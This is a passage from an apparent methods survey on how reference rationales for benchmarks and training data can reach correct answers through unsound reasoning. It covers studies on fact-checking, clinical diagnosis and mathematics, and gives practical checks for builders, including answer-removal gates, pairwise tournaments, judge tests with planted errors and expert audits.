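The researchers chose the 32 problems because the small model had reached the right answer to each at least once in 32 attempts, and every time by unsound reasoning. Each problem was therefore already known to allow a right answer by unsound reasoning, so these percentages are not estimates for ordinary problems. The results do show that strong models sometimes reach right answers this way too. With fewer than 30 solutions per model, only the largest differences, such as that between GPT-5 and o4-mini, are unlikely to be due to chance. All four models date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

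### Fact-checking

Fact-checking is another task with two possible answers. In the main study of it, *Are Rationales Necessary and Sufficient?*, Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026) collected 316,000 claims that fact-checkers had labeled real or fake. Language models wrote a verdict on each claim and a rationale made up of separate checks, often more than ten. The study measured whether the checks in rationales with correct verdicts supported those verdicts, rather than whether the reasoning was sound.

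They removed one step at a time and measured the effect on a scoring model. If *E* is the whole rationale for a claim *x* and *ŷ* is the verdict, the contribution of step *l* is

Δ(*l*) = log P(*ŷ* | *x*, *E*) − log P(*ŷ* | *x*, *E* without step *l*)

A step has a positive value if it makes the verdict more probable. In rationales with correct verdicts, 42.85% of steps had a negative value, and most steps had a value near zero. The researchers also counted how many of the most helpful steps were needed to support the verdict as well as the full rationale did. Two steps were enough in about 2.8% of rationales, and four were enough in about 12.9%.

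These figures don't measure how often reasoning is unsound. If a rationale gives two independent proofs that a photograph is fake, removing either one leaves the verdict just as certain, so both score about zero even though both are true and relevant. The test for sufficiency is also very strict. It requires the verdict's log-probability given the selected steps to reach 0.99 times its log-probability given the full rationale. Because log-probabilities are negative, the selected steps must make the verdict slightly *more* probable than the full rationale does.

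In rationales with wrong verdicts, 41.55% of steps lowered the probability of the verdict, almost the same share as in rationales with correct ones. By this measure, at least, selecting correct verdicts did not favor rationales whose steps consistently supported the verdict.

Wang and colleagues also found that models trained to reason at length wrote more checks and called more claims fake, apparently because a single failed check was enough to decide the verdict. In nearly half of the rationales from gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model, every step had a negative contribution. Like the bias toward "no" described earlier, this tendency to answer "fake" would concentrate unsound rationales on questions whose gold answer is "fake".

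### Clinical diagnosis

Most studies examine only the rationales that pass a filter. Frick, Fast and colleagues (2026) also had clinicians rate rationales that failed, so their study, *MERLIN-DDx*, tests more directly whether filtering selects better reasoning. MERLIN-DDx is a training dataset, not a benchmark, but its builders used rejection sampling on an unusually large scale.

Three language models worked through the records of 10,400 hospital admissions. Each model listed the patient's symptoms, ranked possible diagnoses, revised the ranking using laboratory results, and assigned the standard codes hospitals use to record diagnoses. At every stage, the model wrote 30 candidates and software scored their structured answers against a reference. The pipeline kept the best candidate if its score reached a threshold, and otherwise ran another round, up to a maximum of four rounds and 120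 candidates per stage.

The thresholds were looser than an exact match. In the first ranking, for example, the recorded diagnosis only had to come first or second. The extra rounds raised the share of runs that passed this stage from 59.5% to 82.8%, and the share that passed the coding stage from 22.3% to 37.2%.

Two clinicians on the research team then rated two rationales for each of 42 admissions, without knowing which had passed. One came from the sampling loop, and the same model, Qwen3-32B, had written the other without the loop. They counted a rationale as valid if the patient's record supported its facts and those facts supported the stated diagnosis or code.

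With or without the loop, about 92% of the diagnosis rationales were valid, and 67% of the coding rationales supported the specific code. Accepted and rejected rationales did not differ measurably at either stage, and the software's scores were essentially uncorrelated with the clinicians' ratings.

The sample was too small to rule out a modest benefit. At the diagnosis stage, the clinicians compared 31 accepted rationales with only 11 rejected ones, and a validity rate of 92% leaves little room for improvement. At the coding stage, the 95% confidence interval for the loop's effect ran from a loss of 16.7 percentage points to a gain of 14.3. The clinicians also agreed with each other on only 73% of the coding rationales.

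The filter and the ratings might also not match because the clinicians judged whether the facts supported the diagnosis the model had stated, which was not always the recorded one. A rationale for the wrong disease can count as valid if it cites real symptoms that fit that disease. If the clinicians had also checked whether each rationale ruled out the main alternatives, they might have found fewer valid rationales and perhaps a difference between the accepted and rejected ones.

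Filtering still improved the dataset for training. When Frick and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model, its average score across diagnosis codes (macro-F1) rose from 10.3 with unfiltered rationales to 12.9 with the full thresholds. The audit found no sign that the filtered rationales were sounder, though a builder could easily take the gain as evidence that they were.

### The case that right answers favor sound reasoning

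The best evidence for the answer filter comes from reinforcement learning, where a model attempts each problem many times and training makes the successful attempts more likely. In mathematics, the reward usually depends only on the final answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this reward is enough to make reasoning sounder.

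Their proof depends mainly on one assumption, which they call the Logic Prior. Let α be the chance that a sound rationale leads to the right answer, and β the chance that an unsound one does. The assumption is that α is greater than β. (In the notation used earlier, β is *g*, and α was taken to be 1.) If a share *s* of attempts are sound, the average reward is

μ = *s*α + (1 − *s*)β

The training method compares each attempt's reward with this average. A sound attempt's reward exceeds it by (1 − *s*)(α − β) on average, and an unsound attempt's falls short by *s*(α − β). If 20% of attempts are sound, α is 1 and β is 0.25, then the average reward is 0.4. Sound attempts exceed it by 0.6 on average and unsound ones fall short by 0.15, so training makes sound reasoning more common.

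The assumption is plausible for most problems, and the argument also applies to an answer filter, but the argument concerns only the direction of the change. In the StrategyQA experiment, α was presumably well above 0.54, so the assumption held, yet about 81% of the accepted rationales were unsound. Wen and colleagues also recognize that the assumption can fail when a model has learned a false belief that happens to produce right answers, because training will reinforce that belief.

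#### Counting only sound solutions

To test the argument, Wen and colleagues introduced a measure called CoT-Pass@K. The ordinary measure, Pass@K, is the chance that at least one of *K* attempts reaches the right answer. CoT-Pass@K counts an attempt only if its reasoning is also correct. If *D* of *G* sampled attempts have both a right answer and correct reasoning, the estimate is

CoT-Pass@K = 1 − C(*G* − *D*, *K*) / C(*G*, *K*)

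where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model judged the reasoning several times for each attempt, and the researchers inspected some of the cases where the two measures disagreed.

On AIME 2024 and 2025, Qwen2.5-32B matched the Pass@K of a version trained with reinforcement learning when both had enough attempts. The trained version kept a clear lead up to 1,024 attempts on CoT-Pass@K, which also requires the reasoning to be correct. This is good evidence that rewarding answers improved the reasoning on those problems. Repeated sampling can therefore mislead, since the original model caught up on Pass@K largely by reaching right answers through unsound reasoning. The trained model's advantage was smaller on two easier sets and absent on Minerva, which includes many physics problems.

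Wen and colleagues also tracked the problems used in training. After 400 steps, the model answered most of these correctly nearly every time, but for the median problem, the judge found sound reasoning in only about 70% of the correct solutions. Further training of this kind would not help, because the method relies on differences in reward between attempts, and there are none when every attempt earns the same reward.

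In their main experiment, Mang and colleagues trained a second copy of Qwen3-4B, replacing the answer-only reward with a reward model that scored the whole solution against a rubric for each problem. The share of AIME 2024 problems with at least one sound solution in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%, and miracle steps fell from 175 to 50. Irrelevant errors rose from 67 to 118, which the researchers attribute to longer and more detailed solutions. The two studies are compatible, because rewarding right answers does make reasoning sounder, though rewarding sound reasoning seems to work considerably better.

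### Why the rates differ

The table leaves out the fact-checking study because it did not measure soundness. The clinical figures include rationales that failed the filter.

| Study | Task | Generator | Judge | Judged unsound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kawabata and Sugawara | Yes/no questions | Llama-2 7B | GPT-4, given supporting facts | 81% |
| Mang and colleagues | 32 problems chosen for false positives | Four strong models from 2025 | Human annotators, apparently | 14% to 48% |
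| Wen and colleagues | Mathematics problems used in training | Qwen2.5-32B after reinforcement learning | An 8-billion-parameter model | About 30% on the median problem |
| Frick and colleagues | Assigning diagnosis codes | Qwen3-32B | Two clinicians | About 33% |
| Frick and colleagues | Ranking diagnoses | Qwen3-32B | Two clinicians | About 8% |

Model strength probably explains most of the StrategyQA result. Suppose a much stronger model reasoned soundly on 90% of the same questions, and its unsound attempts still reached the right answer 54% of the time. The unsound share of accepted rationales would fall from 81% to about 6%. Yes/no questions are therefore a problem mainly when they are hard for the generator.

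The length of a rationale also affects how likely it is to contain a fault. The clinicians read a short justification for one diagnosis, while a competition solution may run to dozens of steps. If each step has an independent 2% chance of containing a fault, about 10% of five-step rationales contain at least one, compared with about 45% of 30-step rationales. A builder who needs long derivations therefore can't assume that a low fault rate in short explanations will carry over.

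Changing the judge can also change the rate substantially. Rao and colleagues' human graders found far more false positives than their judge models did. Wen and colleagues' 30% figure could be too low for the same reason, although a small judge may also reject sound steps it fails to follow, which would push the figure up. The standards differ too. A missing check that *x* is not zero would count against a solution in Mang and colleagues' taxonomy, while the clinicians did not require a rationale to rule out other diseases.

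### When the gold answer is wrong

Wrong gold answers are the extreme case, because only unsound rationales can reach them.

Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, found many wrong gold answers in MedCalc-Bench, a benchmark in which models read a patient's notes and calculate a medical score, such as a measure of bleeding risk. Its builders used GPT-3.5 to match patients with scores and GPT-4 to extract the relevant facts, then calculated the gold answers with scripts.

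Ye and colleagues had five copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro recalculate each of the 1,047 test answers without seeing the original. The copies could search the web and run code, and could reply that the notes did not allow an answer. They reached sufficient agreement on 887 questions. On 220 of these the new answer differed from the original by more than 5%, and on another 66 the copies agreed that no answer was possible. These 286 questions make up 27.3% of the test set. A separate audit, in which the model saw the original answers and how the builders had derived them, flagged 26.6%.

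Some of the errors are easy to recognize. In one case GPT-4 apparently confused hemoglobin with albumin, and in another a script counted part of a coma score twice. The gold answer to one question used a sodium correction for high blood sugar, although the patient's blood sugar was low. Any rationale that reached that answer would have to use the same inapplicable formula.

Physicians then calculated 50 of the most disputed answers themselves, in most cases without seeing either existing answer. They agreed with the recalculated answer in 37 cases and with the original in 10. The researchers chose these cases for disagreement, so the 20% agreement with the original answers does not measure their overall accuracy. The check supports the estimate that many original answers are wrong, but the recalculated answers also need review, since 13 of the 50 did not match the physicians'. The five copies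 shared one underlying model, so they could easily make the same mistake.

Wrong answers also affected training. Ye and colleagues trained two copies of an 8-billion-parameter model, rewarding one for matching the original answers and the other for matching the recalculated ones. Late in training, the first copy averaged 38.4% accuracy on the physicians' 50 cases, and the second averaged 51.9%.

#### How common wrong gold answers are

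MedCalc-Bench's error rate is probably unusually high because its builders used older models to produce the answers. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, cite two lower estimates from earlier research: an average of at least 3.3% wrong labels across ten common machine-learning test sets, and errors in 6.49% of questions in MMLU, a widely used general-knowledge benchmark. The 7.5% error rate that reviewers found in MMRB is only slightly higher. In the MERLIN-DDx project, a clinician's diagnosis matched the recorded reference in only 77% of 350 cases, though some of the other patients may have had more than one reasonable diagnosis.

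Even a low rate of wrong gold answers matters once generators are strong. Suppose that 5% of gold answers are wrong and that a builder shows the generator each answer to get a reference for every question. The references for the wrong answers are then all unsound. If 2% of the other references are also unsound, about 6.9% of the whole set is unsound, and wrong gold answers account for nearly three-quarters of that.

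#### Questions that every model misses

Nananukul and Kejriwal also show that wrong gold answers might be easiest to find among the questions that every model misses. They tested twelve models on 3,076 multiple-choice questions from four medical benchmarks, and all twelve missed 107 of them. On 94 of those 107, at least eight models chose the same non-gold answer. One question asks whether the Barthel index, a score of how well a patient manages daily activities, is adequate by itself for measuring outcomes after a stroke. The gold answer is "yes", but all twelve models answered "no", so an answer filter would have discarded all twelve rationales.

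A newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, then audited the gold answers. It judged the gold answer wrong, outdated or ambiguous for 65 of the 107 questions that every model had missed, and for 60 of another 445 on which the four leading models disagreed. These figures don't give an overall error rate, because the researchers selected both groups for difficulty or disagreement and did not audit the other questions. No clinician confirmed the verdicts, and Claude Opus 5.5 may share some of the errors that led the other models to agree. Nananukul and Kejriwal therefore describe the questions that every model missed as needing review, not as confirmed errors.

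The auditor questioned 61% of the gold answers that every model had missed, but only 13% of those on which the leading models disagreed. This difference is still useful when expert time is limited. Among the questions that strong generators keep failing, a builder should probably have experts first check those where several generators give the same alternative answer.

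## How to check reference reasoning before using it

Once every rationale in a set ends in the gold answer, the builder has to find the unsound ones without paying an expert to read them all. The six checks below are ordered roughly from cheapest to most expensive. Each misses some faults, so a builder will usually need several.

### Record every attempt

For each question, the builder should record how many attempts the generator made, how many reached the gold answer, and which one became the reference. A builder who stopped at the first match should draw a few more attempts, because a single success is a poor estimate of the pass rate. If the generator saw the gold answer, its matches don't indicate how difficult the question is, so the builder needs a separate set of attempts made without access to the answer.

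The builder then sets aside every question on which the generator does no better than guessing. For multiple-choice questions, the builder tests this with Schumann and Riezler's solvability formula. An expert should check the questions set aside for ambiguity or wrong gold answers before anyone discards them.

Gold answers also need checking at this stage, because most of the later checks depend on their being correct. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions, and judged 16 of the gold answers incorrect or unphysical. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes several screens for training data that would also suit a benchmark. Beam's developers dropped questions on which a strong model did worse than a weak one, and questions that referred to a missing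 figure, contradicted themselves or allowed more than one reading. They also had several independent solvers work out each answer and kept the question only if the solvers agreed, although solvers that share a false belief will still agree on a wrong answer.

A question's pass rate measures how often the model answers it correctly, which doesn't show whether a given rationale is sound. For example, a model that always simplifies 16/64 by cancelling the sixes gets the correct answer, 1/4, and has a pass rate of 100%, even though cancelling digits is not a valid method.

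### Make guessing harder

*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) includes a rubric for how easily a model could guess a benchmark's answers. Under this rubric, the problem is minimal if guessing would succeed less than 10% of the time, and at least moderate otherwise. Questions with four or ten options therefore have at least a moderate problem, since a random guess would succeed 25% or 10% of the time.

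For hard questions, even a 10% chance of guessing the right answer lets through too many unsound rationales. In the earlier hard-question example, moving from four options to ten lowers the unsound share of accepted rationales only from 83% to 66%, while an open answer that a guess would match 1% of the time lowers it to 16%. Open answers are therefore better than extra options wherever the question allows them.

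A benchmark builder can remove the multiple-choice options while generating references and restore them for the published version. The main added work is checking that the questions are still valid without them. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, converted 166 multiple-choice questions from Portuguese mathematics exams to open form. Two native speakers checked that each question had a single answer and made sense without its options.

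On open-ended questions, a model can still repeat an answer it has memorized or reach the right number through errors that cancel out.

### Remove the final answer

PACE, the training method of Rao and colleagues, includes a test for reasoning that does not lead to its own conclusion. When a model fails a problem twice, it sees one of its failed attempts and the gold answer, and writes a corrected solution. Since the model could simply copy the answer, the solution has to pass a gate:

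1. Strip the final answer from the solution, leaving only the reasoning *r*.
2. Give the model the question *x* and the reasoning *r*, and have it supply the answer. It always takes the most probable next token, so that the result does not depend on random sampling.
3. Keep the solution only if this new answer matches the gold answer *y*, that is, if G(*x*, *r*) = *y*.

The gate is good at catching gaps. In the STaR example about Billy's wife, the rationale describes waiting at an airport but ends with the train station as the answer. Given the rationale without its last line, a model would probably answer "airport", so the gate would reject the rationale. It should also catch many of the miracle steps that Mang and colleagues found.

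The gate requires one short generation per reference. The evidence for it is encouraging but indirect. Without the gate, the average score of a Llama 3.1 8B model trained with PACE fell from 22.2% to 21.0% on five mathematics benchmarks. When Rao and colleagues replaced 20% of the gold answers with "0", PACE found a solution matching the false answer in only 4.9% of cases, even though the correction prompt supplied that answer. They credit the gate for this. However, a more plausible wrong answer would be easier to argue for, and they did not measure how many of the solutions that passed were sound.

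#### Why a false argument can pass

The gate shows only that a model reaches the answer when given the reasoning. Rao and colleagues overstate this when they describe the gate as checking that the reasoning entails the answer. For example, a rationale in which the sixes in 16/64 are cancelled leads to the correct answer, 1/4, through an invalid step.

One of their own published corrections has this kind of fault. In the problem, *z* is a pure imaginary number, (2 + *i*)*z* = 1 + *ai*³, and the task is to find |*a* + *z*|. The solution sets *z* = *bi*, derives *b* = −1 and 2*b* = *a*, and then states that *a* = 2, although those equations give *a* = −2. The correct equation is 2*b* = −*a*, so the two mistakes cancel. The final answer, √5, is the same for either sign of *a*, so a model given these steps will probably reach it whether or not it detects the error.

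That solution also states √5 twice before its final line, so removing only that line would leave the answer in the text. The cut has to come before the answer first appears.

The gate is informative only if the rationale makes the model more likely to succeed. A strong model may solve the question whatever the rationale contains, so the builder should first run it on the question alone. In PACE, one could reasonably assume that the rationale helped, since the same model had just failed twice. But a weak model is easier to mislead. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B, acting as a judge on factual questions, often rejected a wrong answer at first and then accepted it after seeing the reasoning.

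### Compare accepted rationales in pairs

If several rationales for a question survive, the builder has to choose one. Kawabata and Sugawara propose a knockout tournament called Rationale Enhancement through Pairwise Selection (REPS), which starts with eight rationales that all reach the gold answer. The model that wrote them reads two at a time, along with the question and the answer, and picks the one that is more factual and consistent. The model votes five times per match, and the winner goes through to the next round. A full tournament takes seven matches, or 35 comparisons, whereas comparing every pair would take 28 matches.

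Kawabata and Sugawara trained one verifier, a model that scores solutions, on the winners and another on solutions that had only passed the answer filter. They did not measure how many of the winners were sound. To compare the verifiers, they had each one choose among five solutions to each test question: one with a valid rationale, two with the right answer but a flawed rationale, and two with the wrong answer. The table shows how often each verifier chose the valid one, where chance is 20%. The middle column is for a verifier trained on rationales that the model had scored one at a time.

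| Test set | Answer filter only | Scored one at a time | Tournament |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 38.9% | 45.0% | 53.1% |
| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | 36.0% | 40.7% | 40.9% |
| StrategyQA (yes/no questions) | 30.1% | 30.4% | 39.0% |

The tournament clearly helped on ARC-Challenge and StrategyQA, but on DROP it did no better than individual scoring. The verifiers' accuracy at picking right answers rose by only 0.2 to 2.4 percentage points, so anyone who measured only final answers would have missed most of the benefit. These results all come from Llama-2 7B, an old and weak model. *V1* (2026) also found, with newer models, that comparing solutions in pairs worked better than scoring them individually for the same amount of computation.

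#### Drift toward longer text

When Kawabata and Sugawara enlarged the tournament, raising the number of candidates from 4 toward 64 and the votes per match from 3 toward 20, the winners became longer and the verifiers became less accurate. They attribute this to a slight preference for long text that builds up over many comparisons. This is a serious drawback because Schumann and Riezler found that the longest accepted rationale was sound much less often than a random one. A builder should keep the tournament small and check whether the winners are longer than the average candidate.

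Judge models also tend to favor a rationale because of its position in the prompt. Kawabata and Sugawara alternated the order, but with five votes one rationale still comes first three times. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) handles this more cleanly by showing the judge each pair in both orders and counting its preference only if it is the same both times. Otherwise the winner is random. The judge can also state no preference, which is useful when both rationales are equally good or bad.

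The winner of a tournament still needs the other checks, because a tournament produces a winner even if every candidate is unsound. If every right-answer rationale from Llama-2 7B on StrategyQA had the same 19% chance of being valid, about 19% of eight-candidate tournaments (0.81⁸) would contain no valid rationale. The true share is probably higher, because valid rationales tend to cluster on easy questions.

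*Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) combines many candidate rationales into a graph and keeps only the steps that many of them share, rather than choosing a single rationale. This should remove one-off errors, but it would keep the cancelled sixes if most candidates made that mistake.

### Check steps against something outside the model

The gate and the tournament both rely on a model's reading of the text. An outside check, such as the chemistry software that Guo and colleagues used, is more trustworthy where one exists. A builder can also turn a rationale's method into a short program and run it on other numbers. For example, a method that simplifies fractions by cancelling shared digits would fail on 12/24, giving 1/4 instead of 1/2.

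Factual claims need to be checked against sources. *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton et al., 2024) separates checking facts from checking logic. In one task, annotators compared each factual step with up to three Wikipedia paragraphs. In the other, they assumed the facts were true and judged whether each step followed from the earlier ones. For example, if a rationale gives Texas 39.53 million people and California 39.24 million, it follows logically that Texas has more people, even though the Texas figure is wrong.

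Of 1,002 answers from three older models, 77% had at least one step that the paragraphs did not fully support, while 18.5% had a logical error. But when Jacovi and colleagues examined 40 of the unsupported steps, they found that 21 were true. In most of these cases, the paragraph was relevant but the reader also needed some background knowledge. A person should therefore review unsupported steps rather than having them rejected automatically.

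Builders who write their own questions can draw the reasoning from a textbook and check it against the same text. In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues, 2026), a model wrote the solution steps before the question, and each step applied a concept from a textbook chapter. A second model then checked the steps against the chapter, which is easier than solving the problem from scratch. The method produced 1,854 problems in machine learning and finance for $515, or about 28 cents each. It can't help builders who start with existing exam questions.

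#### Judge models accept too much

Where no rule or source is available, builders often turn to a judge model. Kohli, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering*, using 40 real cases from pediatric urology. A small model recommended the next clinical step and explained why, and two physicians labeled the 305 segments of its reasoning. Eight judge models accepted 82% to 99% of the good segments but rejected only 4% to 43% of those the physicians had marked as wrong, inconclusive or partly true.

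In one case, the rationale cited real facts about the patient, including a mild varicocele (an enlarged vein) and a narrowed urinary opening. It then moved toward reassurance and no further imaging, but the physician wanted an assessment of urine flow, possible surgery and follow-up imaging. Each observation in the rationale sounded reasonable, which is probably why judge models have trouble rejecting this kind of reasoning.

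Kohli and colleagues propose a support graph instead. A model decides only whether a small group of earlier segments supports a later one. A program then accepts a segment if some group supports it and every member of that group traces back to the case description. The program calls a segment an orphan if nothing supports it, and unsupported if its support doesn't trace all the way back. This distinction helps with repairs, since an orphan probably needs a fact or a source, while an unsupported segment needs a better argument. Orphans were four to seven times as common as unsupported segments in the medical cases, but about as common in olympiad mathematics.

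The graph rejected 51% to 64% of the problematic segments, but also 41% to 48% of the good ones. It scored 0.55 to 0.58 on a balanced measure that penalizes one-sided judges, compared with 0.57 for the best direct judge and 0.5 for random guessing. About 62% of the segments accepted by the best version of the graph were good, compared with 63% of those accepted by Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a direct judge and 52% of all segments. The evidence that judges accept too much is therefore stronger than the evidence that the graph is a good replacement. The graph also checks only whether claims are supported within the text, so it can accept reasoning that follows consistently from a false premise.

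#### Test the judge with planted errors

A builder can easily test whether a judge model is useful. Taşaltı and colleagues took 720 mathematics solutions with correct answers and made four edited copies of each. The table shows roughly how often three judge models accepted each version.

| Version | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | R1-distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One number changed mid-solution | 93% | 98% | 92% |
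| Last quarter of the reasoning deleted | 85% | 92% | 87% |
| Only the final answer changed | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| Answer changed everywhere it appears | 25% | 54% | 62% |

None of the judges reacted to a wrong number in the middle of a solution, and they usually accepted solutions with the last quarter missing. The two larger judges rejected most wrong final answers, but rejected fewer when the same wrong value ran through the whole solution. Wen and colleagues used R1-distill as their judge, so their estimates of unsound reasoning are less certain.

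The edits were automatic, and Taşaltı and colleagues did not check by hand whether each changed number affected later steps, so some of the acceptances may be reasonable. But a judge that accepts damaged solutions as often as intact ones should not decide which references to keep. Taşaltı and colleagues recommend running this test on several hundred solutions before using a judge, and publishing the result. Detailed instructions, such as the list of reasoning flaws in the judge prompt of *Beyond Correctness* (2025), may help, but a judge that has them still needs to be tested.

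#### Hide the gold answer from the judge

Yeadon and colleagues had eight judge models look for errors in 237 physics solutions by three leading models. Giving the judges the correct answer raised their average balanced accuracy from 0.64 to 0.80. Nearly all of the gain in finding errors came from solutions with wrong answers, which an answer filter would already have removed. When a solution had the right answer but contained an error, the detection rate fell by 8 percentage points (95% interval from a fall of 20 to a rise of 3). There is therefore no sign that supplying the answer helped judges find errors in the solutions a benchmark builder would still need to check.

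Showing judges a wrong gold answer can make them miss errors. Yeadon and colleagues gave judges solutions with wrong answers and told them those answers were correct. The judges flagged 39 percentage points fewer of these solutions than when they saw no answer. In 177 cases, a judge had earlier found the exact step where the reasoning first went wrong, but it accepted the solution in 98 of them when the prompt included the false answer. Reference reasoning always agrees with the gold answer, so if that answer is wrong, a judge that sees it is likely to miss the error in the reasoning too.

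### Have experts audit a sample

The earlier checks remove some faulty references, but estimating how many remain requires experts to read the references carefully. This audit must be designed so that the experts don't just confirm the filter's decisions.

1. Group the references by the number of attempts they took, and draw a random sample from each group.
2. Add rationales that the answer filter rejected, preferably for the same questions.
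3. Remove the final answer from every rationale, and hide the gold answer, the number of attempts and whether the rationale passed.
4. Have the expert solve the question before reading the rationale.
5. Give some of the rationales to two experts, to measure how well they agree.

Comparing rejected rationales with accepted ones shows whether the filter favors sound reasoning. The MERLIN-DDx audit included rejected rationales, but too few to detect a modest benefit from filtering. With 300 accepted and 100 rejected rationales, a builder could usually detect a difference between unsound rates of 5% and 15% in the two groups.

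#### What counts as unsound

Experts need a written standard for what counts as an error. Yeadon and colleagues asked their experts to identify the first step that makes a false claim. Abandoning an approach did not count as an error, but making a false claim while trying it did. In a pilot, pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error but only 43% of the time on the exact step, so the estimate should rest on the yes/no judgment. Some cases will remain unresolved. In the study by Jacovi and colleagues, 18% of answers had at least one step on which no three of the five annotators agreed.

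It also matters whether the argument depends on the error. Of the 154 physics solutions with right answers, 24 (16%) contained a false step, but only two (1%) had a substantive failure in the argument for the answer. The other errors were in abandoned or repaired attempts, side remarks, or calculations that did not affect the conclusion. If a builder records both figures, readers can choose which standard to apply.

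#### How many to read

Suppose that experts read a simple random sample of 300 references and find 15 unsound. The estimated rate is 5%. The Wilson formula gives a 95% interval for a share *p* in a sample of *n*:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

The interval is about 3% to 8% for 15 faults in 300, and about 2% to 11% for 5 in 100. A small sample can contain no faults even when the error rate is substantial. Experts working with Islam and colleagues found no incorrect solutions in a random sample of 22 personal finance problems, but the error rate could still be as high as about 15%. They also found none in 80 corporate finance problems, where the upper limit is about 5%, and found three in 100 machine learning problems.

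Those experts needed about 24 minutes per problem, so a sample of 300 would take about 120 hours. They also read a separate sample of problems that at least one of two strong models had missed. This is a sensible way to look for errors, but a builder should not include such a sample when estimating the overall error rate.

If the groups differ in size, the builder has to weight the results. In this invented example, experts read 100 references from each of three groups.

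| Attempt that passed | References | Unsound in sample of 100 | Estimated unsound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,400 | 2 | 48 |
| 2–4 | 450 | 10 | 45 |
| 5–16 | 150 | 30 | 45 |

The experts found 42 of the 300 sampled references unsound, or 14%, but the estimate for the whole set is 138 in 3,000, or 4.6%. The last group contains 5% of the references but about a third of the unsound ones, so having experts rewrite all 150 references in that group would be a good use of their time. Correcting only the 42 found in the sample would leave nearly 100 unsound references in the rest of the set.

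### What to do with a failed reference

If the method is right and one step is wrong, someone can rewrite the step. The new version should go through the checks again, since a repair can introduce new errors. Islam and colleagues automated this, sending each repaired problem back to the start of their checks until it passed or reached the retry limit.

If the method itself is wrong, or the generator almost never solves the question, an expert should write a new reference. If that costs too much, the builder can keep the question and score only its final answer. This is also reasonable when a question has so many valid solutions that no single reference would be fair.

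Dropping a question makes most sense when it is ambiguous or no one can settle the gold answer. Dropping questions changes benchmark scores, so builders should record which ones they removed and why. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a revised version of Humanity's Last Exam, keeps its disputed questions in a separate set so others can help resolve them.

### What to publish

A builder can publish most of the following at little extra cost:

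- for each reference, the generator, whether it saw the gold answer, the number of attempts and any human edits
- for each question, the blind pass rate and the form of the question used to generate the reference
- the number of references that failed each check, and what happened to them
- the judge model's acceptance rates for intact solutions and for solutions with planted errors
- the audit's definition of "unsound", its results for each group and for rejected rationales, the 95% interval, and the agreement between experts

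## How flawed references change benchmark scores

Even after careful checking, a benchmark will probably contain some unsound references. How much they distort its results depends on how the benchmark uses references in scoring. A scorer can match a response's steps to the reference's, rate the overall similarity of the two, or show the reference to a judge model.

### Step matching

In step matching, the scorer splits both the reference and the tested model's rationale into steps and counts how many correspond. Recall (*R*) is the share of the reference's steps that appear in the model's rationale. Precision (*P*) is the share of the model's steps that match a step in the reference. The F1 score, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), is a common way to combine them and is high only when both are high.

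Suppose the stored reference for simplifying 16/64 has three steps: both numbers contain a 6, the sixes cancel, and the result is 1/4. A model that writes the same steps scores 100% on precision, recall and F1. Another model writes four steps: both numbers divide by 16, 16 ÷ 16 = 1, 64 ÷ 16 = 4, and the result is 1/4. Only its last step matches the reference, so its precision is 25%, its recall is 33% and its F1 score is 29%. If the reference used the division steps instead, the two models' F1 scores would swap.

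Step matching can penalize a correct solution for using a different method, even when the reference is sound. For example, a model that divides by 4 twice would match few of the steps in a reference that divides by 16 once. This is why Jiang and colleagues had their annotators write out every method for MME-CoT. But a flawed reference does more harm, because every sound solution must differ from it at the flawed step.

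A scorer can reduce the harm by counting a step toward precision whenever a judge finds it correct, even if it is not in the reference. The model that divides then has 100% precision but still only 33% recall, for an F1 score of 50%. If the judge rejects the cancelling step, the other model has 67% precision and 100% recall, so its unsound rationale still scores higher, with an F1 of 80%.

Larger units make matching less sensitive to wording. *VERIFY* (Bi, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 600 visual puzzles, divides each reference into three stages: recognizing the relevant features, finding the pattern, and deducing the answer. A language model compares each stage with the tested model's reasoning. But if the reference describes the wrong pattern, a model that finds the right one will still lose credit for that stage.

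### Similarity ratings

A similarity rating gives one number for the whole rationale. Software can calculate it by converting two texts into embeddings, vectors that represent their meaning, and taking the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and lower when the texts have less in common. *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (2025) used this method to compare the reasons models and a human rater gave for their scores. The lowest similarity was 0.21 for GPT-4 and 0.44 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

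Embeddings capture a rationale's subject matter better than the validity of its reasoning. Both rationales for 16/64 discuss the same fraction and reach the same answer, so they would probably have similar vectors. A flawed reference may therefore distort scores less here than in step matching, but only because comparing embeddings is a weak test of reasoning. A rationale that repeats a sign error in the reference will still usually score slightly higher than one that corrects it.

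A judge model can also provide the rating. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) uses a metric that prompts a judge twice, swapping the order of the reference and the tested answer. Each time, the judge gives 0 for no agreement, 2 for partial agreement or 4 for exact agreement. The final score is the average rating divided by 4, so ratings of 4 and 2 give 0.75. Swapping the order reduces the effect of position, but both prompts contain the same reference, so any flaw in it affects both ratings.

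### Judges that read the reference

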